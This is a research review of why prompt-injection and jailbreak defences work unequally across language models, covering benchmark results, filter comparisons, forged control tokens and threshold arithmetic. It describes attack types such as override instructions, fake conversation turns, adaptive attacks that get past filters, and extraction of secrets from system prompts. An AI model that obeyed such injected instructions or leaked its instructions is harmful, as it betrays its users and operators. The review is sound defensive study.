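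The result still depends on what counts as success. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models as command-line agents and scored each run with both a program and a language model judge. The attack success rate (ASR) against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 11.4% when scored by the program and 3.2% when scored by the judge. They warn against reading the lower figure as robustness, because a spending limit had cut those runs short. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), some attacks also had to keep the agent's visible reply from revealing the injection. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

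A filter that rejects a whole document can also keep an agent from finishing the user's task, so evaluators report utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) put a detector called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which already resisted more than 90% of a fixed set of attacks. The detector stopped the rest of those attacks, but utility without any attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

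### Two models behind the same filters

Wang and colleagues, who developed DataFilter, tested the same defences on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 SEP tasks. One was PromptGuard, a small classifier that checks only the incoming material. With PromptGuard in place, injections that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 7.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 38.0% of the time on Llama.

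PromptGuard stopped about 39 of the 111 attacks that worked on undefended GPT-4o (35%) and 313 of the 693 that worked on undefended Llama (45%), so if anything it did better on Llama. It seems to protect GPT-4o far better because only 11.1% of attacks worked on GPT-4o without the filter, compared with 69.3% on Llama. The gap between the two reductions is weak evidence of a real difference, since GPT-4o had few successful attacks to stop and its answers vary between runs.

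The next table gives the ASR, in percent, for three of the six attack types. "Override" is the attack just described. "Fake reply" adds an invented answer, so that the user's task looks finished, and then adds an override. "Fake conversation" adds several invented turns before the injected instruction. These attacks imitate a conversation in plain text and don't forge the control tokens that mark who is speaking.

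| Defence | GPT-4o, override | Llama, override | GPT-4o, fake reply | Llama, fake reply | GPT-4o, fake conversation | Llama, fake conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 69.3 | 13.0 | 91.7 | 4.9 | 89.8 |
| PromptGuard | 7.2 | 38.0 | 4.8 | 33.7 | 5.3 | 87.2 |
| PromptArmor | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 58.5 |
| Spotlighting | 9.7 | 68.5 | 4.6 | 90.7 | 4.8 | 72.0 |
| DataFilter | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

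PromptGuard caught 63% of the fake-reply injections that each model would otherwise have obeyed. This lowered the attack's success rate by 58 percentage points on Llama but only 8 on GPT-4o, which obeyed far fewer of these injections without the filter.

With PromptArmor, which used GPT-4.1 to find the injected text, the fake-conversation attack still succeeded 3.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 58.5% of the time on Llama. The filter stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on each model. GPT-4o's rate was low mostly because it obeyed few of these injections even without the filter.

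Spotlighting is different because it relies on the model. It puts delimiters around outside material and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Against the fake reply, it stopped 65% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-4o and 1% of those on Llama. Different baselines can't explain that gap, so GPT-4o must have made much better use of the delimiters.

GPT-4o and Llama had similarly low ASRs with DataFilter. Across all six attack types, the undefended ASR was between 5% and 36% on GPT-4o and between 69% and 95% on Llama. With DataFilter, it was at most 3.4% on GPT-4o and 4.6% on Llama, and the two never differed by more than 3 points on the same attack. Llama's ASR therefore fell much more in absolute terms. Against the override attack, it fell by 67 points, compared with 10 for GPT-4o.

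Wang and colleagues also used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the injection arrives in the output of a simulated tool. GPT-4o was more vulnerable there, with an undefended ASR of 34.4% for plainly worded injections, compared with 23.1% for Llama. PromptGuard barely changed either rate. When the injection opened with a conspicuous order to ignore previous instructions, PromptGuard cut the ASR from about 38% to 0.2% or less on both models. PromptGuard's effect therefore depended much more on the injection's wording than on the model behind the filter. DataFilter kept the ASR at or below 2.1% for both models and both wordings.

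### How far these results carry over

*PIArena* (2026) retested both filters with a Qwen3-4B model on 13 datasets and found DataFilter much weaker. For plain injections, the average ASR fell from 56% to 37% with DataFilter and to 30% with PromptGuard. For an attack that rewrites its injections in response to the defence, it fell from 99% to 58% with DataFilter and to 92% with PromptGuard. (The paper's text gives higher rates for DataFilter on fixed attacks, but those figures match the utility columns of its own results.)

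The retest changed both the model and the test material, so it can't show that DataFilter works badly with Qwen. The material probably matters a great deal, both to how often an undefended model obeys injections and to how many the filter catches. PIArena's injections are disguised as promotions, phishing messages, service outage notices and the like, which may look less like commands than SEP's do. Without a defense, GPT-4o obeyed 92% of the plain injections on one PIArena dataset, compared with 14% on SEP.

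Tests of the same named defence can also use different filters. Shi and colleagues protected a GPT-4.1 agent with PromptArmor and varied only the model that looked for injections. The ASR was 6.8% with GPT-3.5 as the detector and 0% with GPT-4.1. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), each agent's own model looked for injections. PromptArmor cut the ASR from 25% to 5% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 45% to 12.5% on GPT-4o mini. Because the detector changed with the agent, these results don't compare one filter on two agents, and each run had only 40 cases.

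As with jailbreaks, defences that rewrite the input or instruct the agent worked unevenly across models. Nguyen and colleagues tried five defences on five models, using tasks on which attacks often succeeded. Paraphrasing cut the average ASR by 16 points but raised the ASR by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B. An explicit warning against injected instructions worked best, cutting the average from 58.2% to 14.3%, compared with about 44% for each of two guard models. But the warning raised utility by 42 points on one Gemini model and lowered it by 17 on Gemma-3-12B. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) similarly reports that a detector substantially reduced the ASR on all four models tested, while prompting defences were inconsistent and sometimes no better than no defence.

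The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple command-line agent they used for their other results, against the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 worked again. Some of the drop would probably occur on any second run, because they replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once. Still, a model's baseline in one agent may not apply to another.

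None of these filters works well against a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues report an adaptive attack run by a language model with information about the defence. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against undefended AgentDojo agents, 94% with PromptGuard and 83% with DataFilter. Some injections got past DataFilter because they were worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

### Checking for a known secret

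Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler kind of filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as a login token, in the system prompt. An attacking language model tried to extract them through the chat window, sending ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and rewriting the most successful ones. Because the attacks came directly through the chat, the test did not cover injection through outside material.

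Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Written security rules failed at round 49. Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt leaked almost nothing in the first 25 rounds but failed at round 277. An output filter in the application's own code, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, allowed no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks. However, they also describe those attacks as six runs of 5,000, three with the filter alone and three with every defence combined, which would total 30,000.

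They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Each individual defence did, but the combination without the output filter leaked in only 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a severity score of at most 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so none of these leaks can have included one.

Deep and colleagues tested the output filter only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety settings off. In their comparison between models, which used no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked all three secrets under default settings. Gemini and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Because each model was also its own attacker, Claude's slower pace could reflect a weaker attack as well as stronger resistance.

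There is still good reason to expect the filter to work on the other two models. If a model reveals a secret word for word, the filter finds it, whichever model wrote the response. Hence

residual leak rate = baseline leak rate × share of leaks that alter the secret's text

A guard model that judges harm has no such list to check against. Harmful answers can take many forms, and the guard may detect those written in one model's style but miss those written in another's.

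The choice of model matters again if the attacker asks for the secret in an altered form, such as a code. A model that follows this request reliably will leak more past the filter than one that makes mistakes. Deep and colleagues' scoring also searched for exact text, so it couldn't detect such leaks. Their result of zero leaks shows that the filter catches exact copies, but secrets may still have got out in altered form. They acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a second check for meaning. An agent's filter would also have to cover tool calls, since the agent can use them to send a secret out without showing it to the user.

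### Safeguards on several Claude models

Developers' own tests cover newer models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it published results for its browser agent with two generations of safeguards. The tests used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
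|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The original safeguards gave relative reductions of 5% to 22%, depending on the model, while the improved ones gave a much more even 80% to 86%. The improved safeguards also guide the model's behaviour when a classifier flags an injection, rather than only blocking it, so part of the protection still depends on how the model responds.

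Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison for four newer models. Anthropic's "probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic doesn't say in the card's section on prompt injection whether the probes read the model's internal activations, as probes usually do, or whether they were tuned for each model. The attacks and the number of attempts were the same with and without safeguards, so the before-and-after comparison for each model is fair. But differences in results between models may be partly due to differences between the probes.

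In the coding test, with extended thinking on, the probes cut the attack success rate per attempt by about 70% on Opus 4.8 (from 7.03% to 2.09%), Opus 5 (from 0.56% to 0.18%) and Sonnet 5 (from 0.31% to 0.09%). On Mythos 5 the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The card doesn't explain the exception. Chance may be part of it, because those rates amount to only about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, and repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

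In the browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, the ASR ranged from 0.93% on Sonnet 5 to 31.5% on Opus 4.8, again with extended thinking. With both safeguards, one attack in 1,290 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and none succeeded on the other three models. As with DataFilter on SEP, stopping nearly every attack removed most of the difference between models.

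Comparisons between system cards are less reliable. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 card gave Opus 4.8 the same 31.5% without safeguards but 0.5% with them. The figure with safeguards was 0.08% in July, so the safeguards or Anthropic's tests of them had probably changed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports only a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. That score can't be compared with Anthropic's results with and without safeguards.

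## Candidate explanations in trained weights and tokenisation

The same defence can change two models' behaviour differently, even after allowing for their baselines. One possible explanation is that the models differ in their "parameter distribution". Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. The phrase could refer to how many there are, how their values are spread, or what behaviour training has encoded in them. Another possible explanation is tokenisation, which splits text into units called tokens before the model applies its weights. Two models can split the same sentence differently.

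### Parameter count

Niloy and Rahaman gave the same 250 attack prompts to seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to give harmful or partly harmful answers less often. The rank correlation between size and vulnerability was −0.64, where −1 would mean that vulnerability always fell as size rose. With only seven models, a correlation this strong could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

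The direction of the trend depends on what counts as harmful, because most of the answers included in it were only partly harmful. If only fully harmful answers count, the published rates have a correlation of about +0.32 with model size, so larger models look slightly more vulnerable. Size also leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, but Mistral-7B gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 62% of the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B to 29%.

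This correlation is about vulnerability without a guardrail, and a model can be easy to attack and still gain little from a particular defence. Niloy and Rahaman tested defences on only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show an effect of size. PandaGuard, the benchmark of 49 models, offers better evidence. It found that written safety instructions usually stopped a larger share of attacks on the larger models in a family. But developers may change the training data and methods along with the size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

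### The spread of weight values

The statistical distribution of a model's weights describes how often each value occurs. Typical summaries are the average, the spread and the share of extreme values. A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study linking these figures to how much a guardrail helps the model.

There is also reason to expect little from weight distributions, because a model's distribution and its behaviour can each change without the other. Randomly swapping the weights within a layer would ruin the model but leave the distribution exactly as it was. In many networks, doubling one set of weights and halving the set that receives its output changes the distribution but leaves every answer the same. Distribution and behaviour could still be correlated across existing models, for instance if one developer's training method produced both unusual weights and unusual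 refusals.

### Refusal training

Training also encodes in the weights which requests a model refuses and which instructions it obeys. Many guardrails depend on this behaviour. Paraphrasing a prompt, for example, removes a jailbreak but relies on the model to refuse the remaining request.

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase harmful requests that carried an optimised gibberish suffix, then sent the paraphrases to three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent.

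| Model | Request with suffix | Same, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | 95 |

The paraphraser usually removed the suffix, and each model then complied about as often as it did with plain requests. The relative reduction in ASR was 94% on Vicuna, 66% on Guanaco and 8% on Alpaca. Alpaca hardly refused anything even without the suffix, so removing it couldn't restore a refusal. Alpaca's ASR ended slightly below its rate for plain requests because ChatGPT, the paraphraser, sometimes declined to paraphrase, and Alpaca then received that refusal as its prompt.

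Parameter count can't explain these results, because it is the same for all three models. How often each model refuses plain requests explains nearly all of the difference, but only for attacks that paraphrasing can remove.

### Instruction priority

A guardrail made of written instructions depends on which instruction the model follows when two conflict. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested this on five open models. They gave each model 296 texts to classify or answer questions about, and hid an instruction in each text. In one version of the test, the system message only described the task. In the other, the researchers added that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions inside it.

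The extra warning sentence cut the success rate of a plainly worded injection from 58% to 0% on Gemma-4-31B and from 64% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen-3.8-27B the rate fell only from 90% to 65%, and on GPT-OSS-20B it stayed at 98% or 99%. On Ministral-3-8B the rate was 3% without the warning and 0% with it. The benefit doesn't follow model size, since the warning helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama far more than the 20- and 27-billion-parameter models.

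In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a one-sentence reminder on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found a similar spread. The reminder cut the ASR from 69% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 35% on Llama-3-8B. It had less effect on Falcon3-7B, where the ASR fell from 85% to 75%, and none on Qwen2.5-7B, where it stayed between 93% and 95%.

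On the InjecAgent benchmark, the same reminder raised the ASR on all four models, by 1 to 13 points. The effect of a reminder therefore depends on the task as well as the model. InjecAgent's prompts are very long, so a single sentence may have less effect, but this would not explain why the ASR rose.

Neither of these comparisons varied how the models were trained. To say that Gemma gives the system message higher priority than GPT-OSS does is mostly to restate the result. Showing that training causes the difference requires comparing models that differ only in their training.

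### Models with a shared ancestry

The two models that Alotaibi and Ahmed compared share the Llama 2 base model. Fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's tokeniser, so both should split text in the same way. Yet when the same requests carried the same gibberish suffix, the middle-layer probe blocked 22% of them on Vicuna and 93% on Llama-2. If the tokenisers are the same, neither tokenisation nor parameter count can explain that gap.

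This doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused it. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a separate probe for each model. They also ran each model with its own default system prompt, so the full inputs differed even when the user's text was the same.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model that differed only in the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. They gave each of these models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

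Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for two models from different runs with the same size, pretraining data, tokeniser and safety training. This was only slightly higher than the correlation for models trained on different data (0.779).

Chang and colleagues also repeated one run with the same starting weights and data order. The resulting models correlated with the originals and with each other at only 0.844. Small differences in hardware arithmetic can apparently grow during training until two runs differ almost as much as runs started separately. A description of how a model was trained therefore isn't enough for a developer to predict exactly which jailbreaks will succeed.

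A prompt-only filter could protect two models trained on the same data in separate runs unequally, because they are vulnerable to different prompts. The difference is probably small for a broad filter. Chang and colleagues selected the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often, and a model from another run on the same data failed on them about 7% less often. If a filter blocked exactly those prompts, the absolute reduction in failures would be about 7% smaller for the second model.

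A filter aimed at one particular attack could do much worse. Some of the prompts came from 91 reusable jailbreak templates. For models from different training runs on the same data, the same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for models from the same run.

The choice of pretraining data had little influence on which prompts succeeded but more on how many did. It explained about half of the variation in the models' average failure rates (95% interval 12% to 70%). This matters when a guardrail's effect is measured as an absolute reduction in attack success rate, because the reduction cannot exceed the baseline rate.

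Chang and colleagues tested no guardrails, and they measured failure to refuse, which is not the same as giving a harmful answer. Their automated judge missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, which a check against human labels lowered to 28%. The judge's errors don't explain the difference between pretraining runs, because it still appeared when two of the researchers labelled responses from four of the models by hand. It is unknown whether the difference is as large in models with many billions of parameters.

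### Perplexity and the number of tokens

Tokenisation can change the decision of a perplexity filter because perplexity is an average over tokens:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ], summed over i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The negative of the sum is the total negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the whole text is. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

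Suppose two models assign a prompt the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 60 nats, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30. The prompt's perplexity is e³ (about 20.1) for the first model and e² (about 7.4) for the second. If each model scores its own prompts and the filter blocks those with a perplexity above 10, it blocks this prompt only for the first model.

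Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Setting a separate threshold for each model, as Jain and colleagues did, removes part of it. But they set each threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so a single unusual request could determine it. Tokenisation also affects their windowed filter, because ten tokens cover less text if the tokeniser splits words into smaller pieces.

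The published figures don't show how much of this matters in practice. In Jain and colleagues' test, 88.9% of ordinary instructions passed the filter with Vicuna and 94.3% with Guanaco. They added Falcon in a later experiment because its vocabulary is different, which implies that Vicuna and Guanaco share one. If so, the gap of about 5 points comes from the models' predictions and thresholds, not tokenisation.

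If a fixed reference model does the scoring, the target's tokeniser doesn't affect the filter's decision. The tokeniser also doesn't affect the "perplexity filter" that Niloy and Rahaman tested, which scores signs such as special characters and mixed scripts instead of calculating perplexity. That filter left the attack success rate unchanged on both of their models.

### Retokenisation

Retokenisation deliberately changes how text is split into tokens. Many tokenisers build their tokens by repeatedly merging characters and fragments that often occur together. Jain and colleagues randomly skipped some of these merges, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Each tokeniser has its own merges, so the same retokenisation setting can split the same text differently for different models.

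The next table shows the ASR before and after they skipped 40% of the merges.

| Model | Request with suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% → 52% | 6% → 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% → 52% | 31% → 33% |
| Falcon | 70% → 78% | 78% → 73% |

Retokenisation's apparent failure on Falcon, the one model with a different vocabulary, is weak evidence that the vocabulary was responsible. The attacker had optimised the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Falcon, requests with the suffix succeeded less often than plain ones even before retokenisation, so the defence had no working attack to disrupt.

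Retokenisation may weaken refusals of plain requests. On Vicuna, harmful answers to these requests rose from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to refuse normally split requests but not broken-up ones, and they propose including broken-up text in training as a remedy. If they are right, retokenisation can disrupt both attacks and refusals, and the relative size of these effects could differ between models.

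A model may also misunderstand the broken-up request. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that MobiLlama-1B-Chat misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and treated the request as harmless. Such confusion lowers the ASR, but it would also worsen answers to ordinary users. The defence was generally effective in that evaluation, but attacks succeeded 20% to 60% of the time on models in the StableLM family.

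Zhang and colleagues found that retokenisation helped Phi and harmed DeepSeek, but their test doesn't distinguish between several possible causes. The two tokenisers may have split the text into different pieces, one model may read broken words better, or one model's refusals may depend more on seeing whole words.

### When the guard and the target split text differently

A guard model has its own tokeniser, which may split a prompt differently from the target model's. The security company HiddenLayer has reported that some text classifiers, depending on their type of tokeniser, miss attacks that the target model can still interpret.

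If a guard checks only prompts, such a weakness makes protection unequal only if some target models understand the text it misses better than others. A weak model may not understand an oddly written request that a more capable model would answer.

### Control tokens

Chat models read a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Reserved tokens, called control tokens, mark where a system message, a user's turn or a tool's result begins and ends. In open-weight models, the text form of these markers is public. If that text appears in a user's message or a retrieved document, the tokeniser may convert it into the real control token, which lets an attacker forge the start of a new turn.

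Yang and colleagues tested 256 chat tokenisers and found this weakness in all of them. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokeniser treat such markers in messages as ordinary text. With the setting on, 57% of the tokenisers were still open to forgery, including 85% of the 59 from Qwen but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting only covers tokens that the model's publisher has labelled as special, and publishers often don't label the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

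This is the clearest example of tokenisation making the same guardrail protect models unequally, because the weights don't affect it. However, it only measures exposure to forged markers, which a model could still ignore.

Yang and colleagues propose nameless tokenisation, a remedy that doesn't depend on these labels. The software that assembles the conversation inserts the control tokens directly, while a separate encoder that cannot produce them converts the message text to tokens. No text is removed, but a forged marker reaches the model as ordinary characters. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of an attack that forges a new user turn, with and without the warning sentence in the system message.

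| Model | No warning, standard | No warning, nameless | Warning, standard | Warning, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7 | 99.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100.0 | 67.2 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

Without the warning, nameless tokenisation made a difference only on Ministral. The other four models obeyed text that looked like a new turn almost as often as a real one. With the warning, nameless tokenisation roughly halved the ASR on Llama and cut it by three quarters on Ministral. These two models rarely obeyed a plain injection once warned, so the attack depended heavily on the real control tokens. GPT-OSS obeyed the plain injection even with the warning, so changing the tokeniser could not help. How much a tokeniser change helps therefore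 depends on how the model ranks instructions.

The benefit of nameless tokenisation also depends on the wording of the injection. With a second injected instruction and no warning, the attack success rate on Ministral was 66% with standard tokenisation and 68% with nameless tokenisation, so the 33-point benefit disappeared.

For attacks using a forged tool result, the attack success rate without the warning fell from 66% to 15% on Qwen. On Ministral it was close to zero in both cases. The other three models' templates have no tool turns to forge.

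Nameless tokenisation makes the markers impossible to forge, but it sometimes made an attack more successful. When the attacker tried to forge a system message and the real one contained no warning, nameless tokenisation raised the ASR from 9% to 52% on Gemma, from 26% to 91% on Llama and from 0% to 27% on Ministral, but lowered it from 100% to 71% on Qwen. Yang and colleagues note that the marker's text now stays inside the user's turn, where a model may be more likely to act on it.

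The comparisons of written warnings did not use otherwise similar models, but a further test by the same team did. The team used three published versions of one model that share a base model and an instruction-tuning run. One has no special protection against injections. The other two use methods called ISE and ASIDE, which change how the model represents instructions and data.

With nameless tokenisation, the success rate of the forged-system attack fell from 98% to 67% on the unprotected version but rose from 21% to 63% on the ISE version. It was 0% on the ASIDE version with either tokenisation. The same guardrail thus helped one version and harmed another, and the two differ in how their developers built and trained them to separate instructions from data. Because ISE and ASIDE change the model's design as well as its training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trained weights.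 ASIDE was also less accurate on texts without an attack, at 75% compared with 86% for the unprotected version.

### DefensiveTokens

Chen and colleagues' defence, DefensiveTokens, places a few extra input vectors before the prompt. These vectors correspond to no word, and developers optimise them to make the model ignore injected instructions, without changing the model's weights. Despite its name, the defence has little to do with how text is split. The next table shows the ASR, in percent, on 208 tasks for different numbers of these vectors.

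| DefensiveTokens | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Falcon3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.4 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 70.2 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

One vector was enough for the two Llama models, while Falcon and Qwen needed five. Chen and colleagues optimised the vectors separately for each model, so the four models shared a method but not an identical guardrail. The difference suggests that some models' behaviour is easier to redirect from the input, but the training settings may also have played a part, since a setting that suits Llama may not suit Falcon. On Llama-3.1, the ASR with five vectors ranged from 0.5% to 24% depending on the learning rate, which controls the size of each optimisation step.

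Even with five vectors, a stronger attack brought back larger differences between models. When the attacker optimised a suffix with full knowledge of the vectors, the attack success rate was 25% on Llama-3.1 and 74% on Qwen, compared with about 96% on both without the defence. Developers who test only fixed injections could wrongly conclude that five vectors protect all four models about equally.

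Chen and colleagues also found that the optimised vectors contain far larger numbers than the vectors for ordinary tokens. The absolute values in each vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for Llama-3.1's own vocabulary. They take this as a hint that no ordinary wording could do the same job. The result describes the defence in a single model and doesn't show that the spread of a model's own weights affects how much a guardrail helps.

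### Ranking the explanations, and how to test them

Trained behaviour is the best-supported explanation, especially for defences that rely on the model to refuse or to follow a warning. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning several versions of one base model that differ only in their refusal examples, or only in their examples of conflicting instructions. They would keep the tokeniser, chat format and system message fixed and train several copies of each version. If a guardrail's effect differed more between versions than between copies of the same version, training would be the cause.

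The next candidate is the handling of control tokens, whose effect is well established, but only for attacks that forge those tokens. Yang and colleagues' comparison isolates this effect because the visible text is the same with both kinds of tokenisation. Their tasks were simple classification and question answering, so the next step is to repeat the comparison on agents that use real tools.

Chance differences between pretraining runs clearly affect which jailbreaks work, but nobody has shown how much they change a guardrail's benefit. For prompt-only filters, this would be cheap to find out, because Chang and colleagues have published their judge's labels for every prompt. A researcher could run a filter once over the same prompts and calculate, for each model,

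relative reduction = Σ vᵢfᵢ / Σ vᵢ

where vᵢ is how often the model failed to refuse prompt i, and fᵢ is 1 if the filter blocks that prompt and 0 if not. Comparing models from the same run with models from different runs would show how much the run matters. The calculation would measure failures to refuse, so harmful answers would need separate labels.

There is weaker evidence that ordinary differences in tokenisation matter. The perplexity arithmetic is certain, but its practical importance is unclear, and the retokenisation results could have other causes. Researchers could test this by training small models on the same data with two different tokenisers, again with several runs of each, and comparing perplexity per token with perplexity per character. For retokenisation, they would also need to optimise the attack separately on each model, so that they always test the defence against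 an attack that works.

Only suggestive evidence supports parameter count as an explanation. Testing it would require models of several sizes with the same data and safety training, and several runs at each size. Chang and colleagues' models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters could be a starting point, but they may all be too small to follow a long safety instruction, so the result might not extend to larger models.

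The statistical spread of a model's weights ranks last among these explanations and has no direct evidence behind it. Researchers could rescale the weights to change their spread without changing the model's answers. A guardrail that receives only prompts and answers would then work exactly as before, so spread alone can't explain why such a guardrail protects some models more than others. To test whether spread could still help predict a guardrail's benefit, researchers would have to choose a statistic in advance and check its predictions on models from other developers.

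## Setting and testing a guardrail for one deployment

Developers rarely know which of these explanations applies to their own model, but they can measure how often it answers attacks. That rate affects where they should set the guardrail's threshold, because blocking an attack achieves nothing if the model would have refused it anyway.

### A threshold that depends on the model

Many guardrails give each prompt a score and block those above a threshold. Take all the prompts that get one particular score. Let π be the share of them that are attacks, and let c be the target model's compliance rate, the share of those attacks it would answer. Let H be the cost of a harmful answer and F the cost of blocking a harmless request. Allowing a prompt with this score costs πcH on average and blocking it costs (1 − π)F, so the guardrail should block when

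πcH > (1 − π)F

Suppose π is 0.1, H is 100 and F is 5. The expected loss per prompt is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from blocking and 0.1 × c × 100 = 10c from allowing, so the cut-off is a compliance rate of 45%. The guardrail should block the prompt for a model that complies 60% of the time, since allowing it gives an expected loss of 6, but should let it through for a model that complies 20% of the time, since the loss is then 2.

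The same rule can be written as a threshold on the probability of an attack:

π > F / (F + cH)

This gives a threshold of 7.7% for the first model and 20% for the second. If c is 1, the right-hand side becomes F / (F + H), the usual formula when every missed attack does damage. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this formula for security alerts. With the same values of F and H as above, the formula gives a threshold of 4.8%.

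Some systems can also send a doubtful prompt to a reviewer. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which deals with documents that attackers plant in a search system's sources, assigns a fixed cost to each review. If a review costs 3 and the reviewer is always right, review has the lowest cost for the model at 60%, while allowing the prompt still has the lowest cost for the model at 20%.

The attack probability has to reflect how common attacks are in the deployment. Suppose a developer calibrates a guard on a test set that is half attacks, but only one real prompt in 1,000 is an attack. A prompt that the guard rates as 99% likely to be an attack is then only about 9% likely to be one. The compliance rate also has to be the rate for attacks with that score. This may be very different from the model's overall attack success rate (ASR) if the model and the guard recognise the same attacks.

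If the model would refuse a share r of harmless requests anyway, the expected loss from blocking is only (1 − π)(1 − r)F. With r at 50%, the cut-off in the example falls from 45% to 22.5%, so a model that refuses many harmless requests justifies a stricter filter than its compliance rate alone would suggest.

### The case for one strict threshold

A compliance rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may be far too low, because attackers can use a kind that isn't on the list. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested four attacks that disguise the request, and counted an attack as successful if any of its 36 tries per request worked. Success rates ranged from 0% to 98% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the attack. An evaluator who tried only the weakest attack would have concluded that neither model needed a filter for disguised requests.

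The blocking rule is linear in the compliance rate c, so a developer who is unsure of c can use its expected value. Suppose the measured rate is 20%, but there is a probability q that attackers will find a method that always works. The expected rate is then 0.2 + 0.8q, which exceeds the 45% cut-off when q is above about 31%.

Developers also replace models, often more frequently than they replace guardrails. If a developer sets a threshold for the model at 20% and later switches to the one at 60%, the filter will allow prompts that it should now block. In a service that sends requests to several models, the filter may run before the service has chosen which model will answer.

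When the possible harm is severe, one threshold for all models works almost as well as a separate threshold for each. If H is 10,000 instead of 100, the cut-off compliance rate in the example drops to 0.45%, and the filter should block the request for both models. A single strict threshold therefore makes sense for the most dangerous categories of request. Adjusting the threshold for each model makes sense only where the harm is milder and false blocks account for more of the total loss.

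### Thresholds on different harmless traffic

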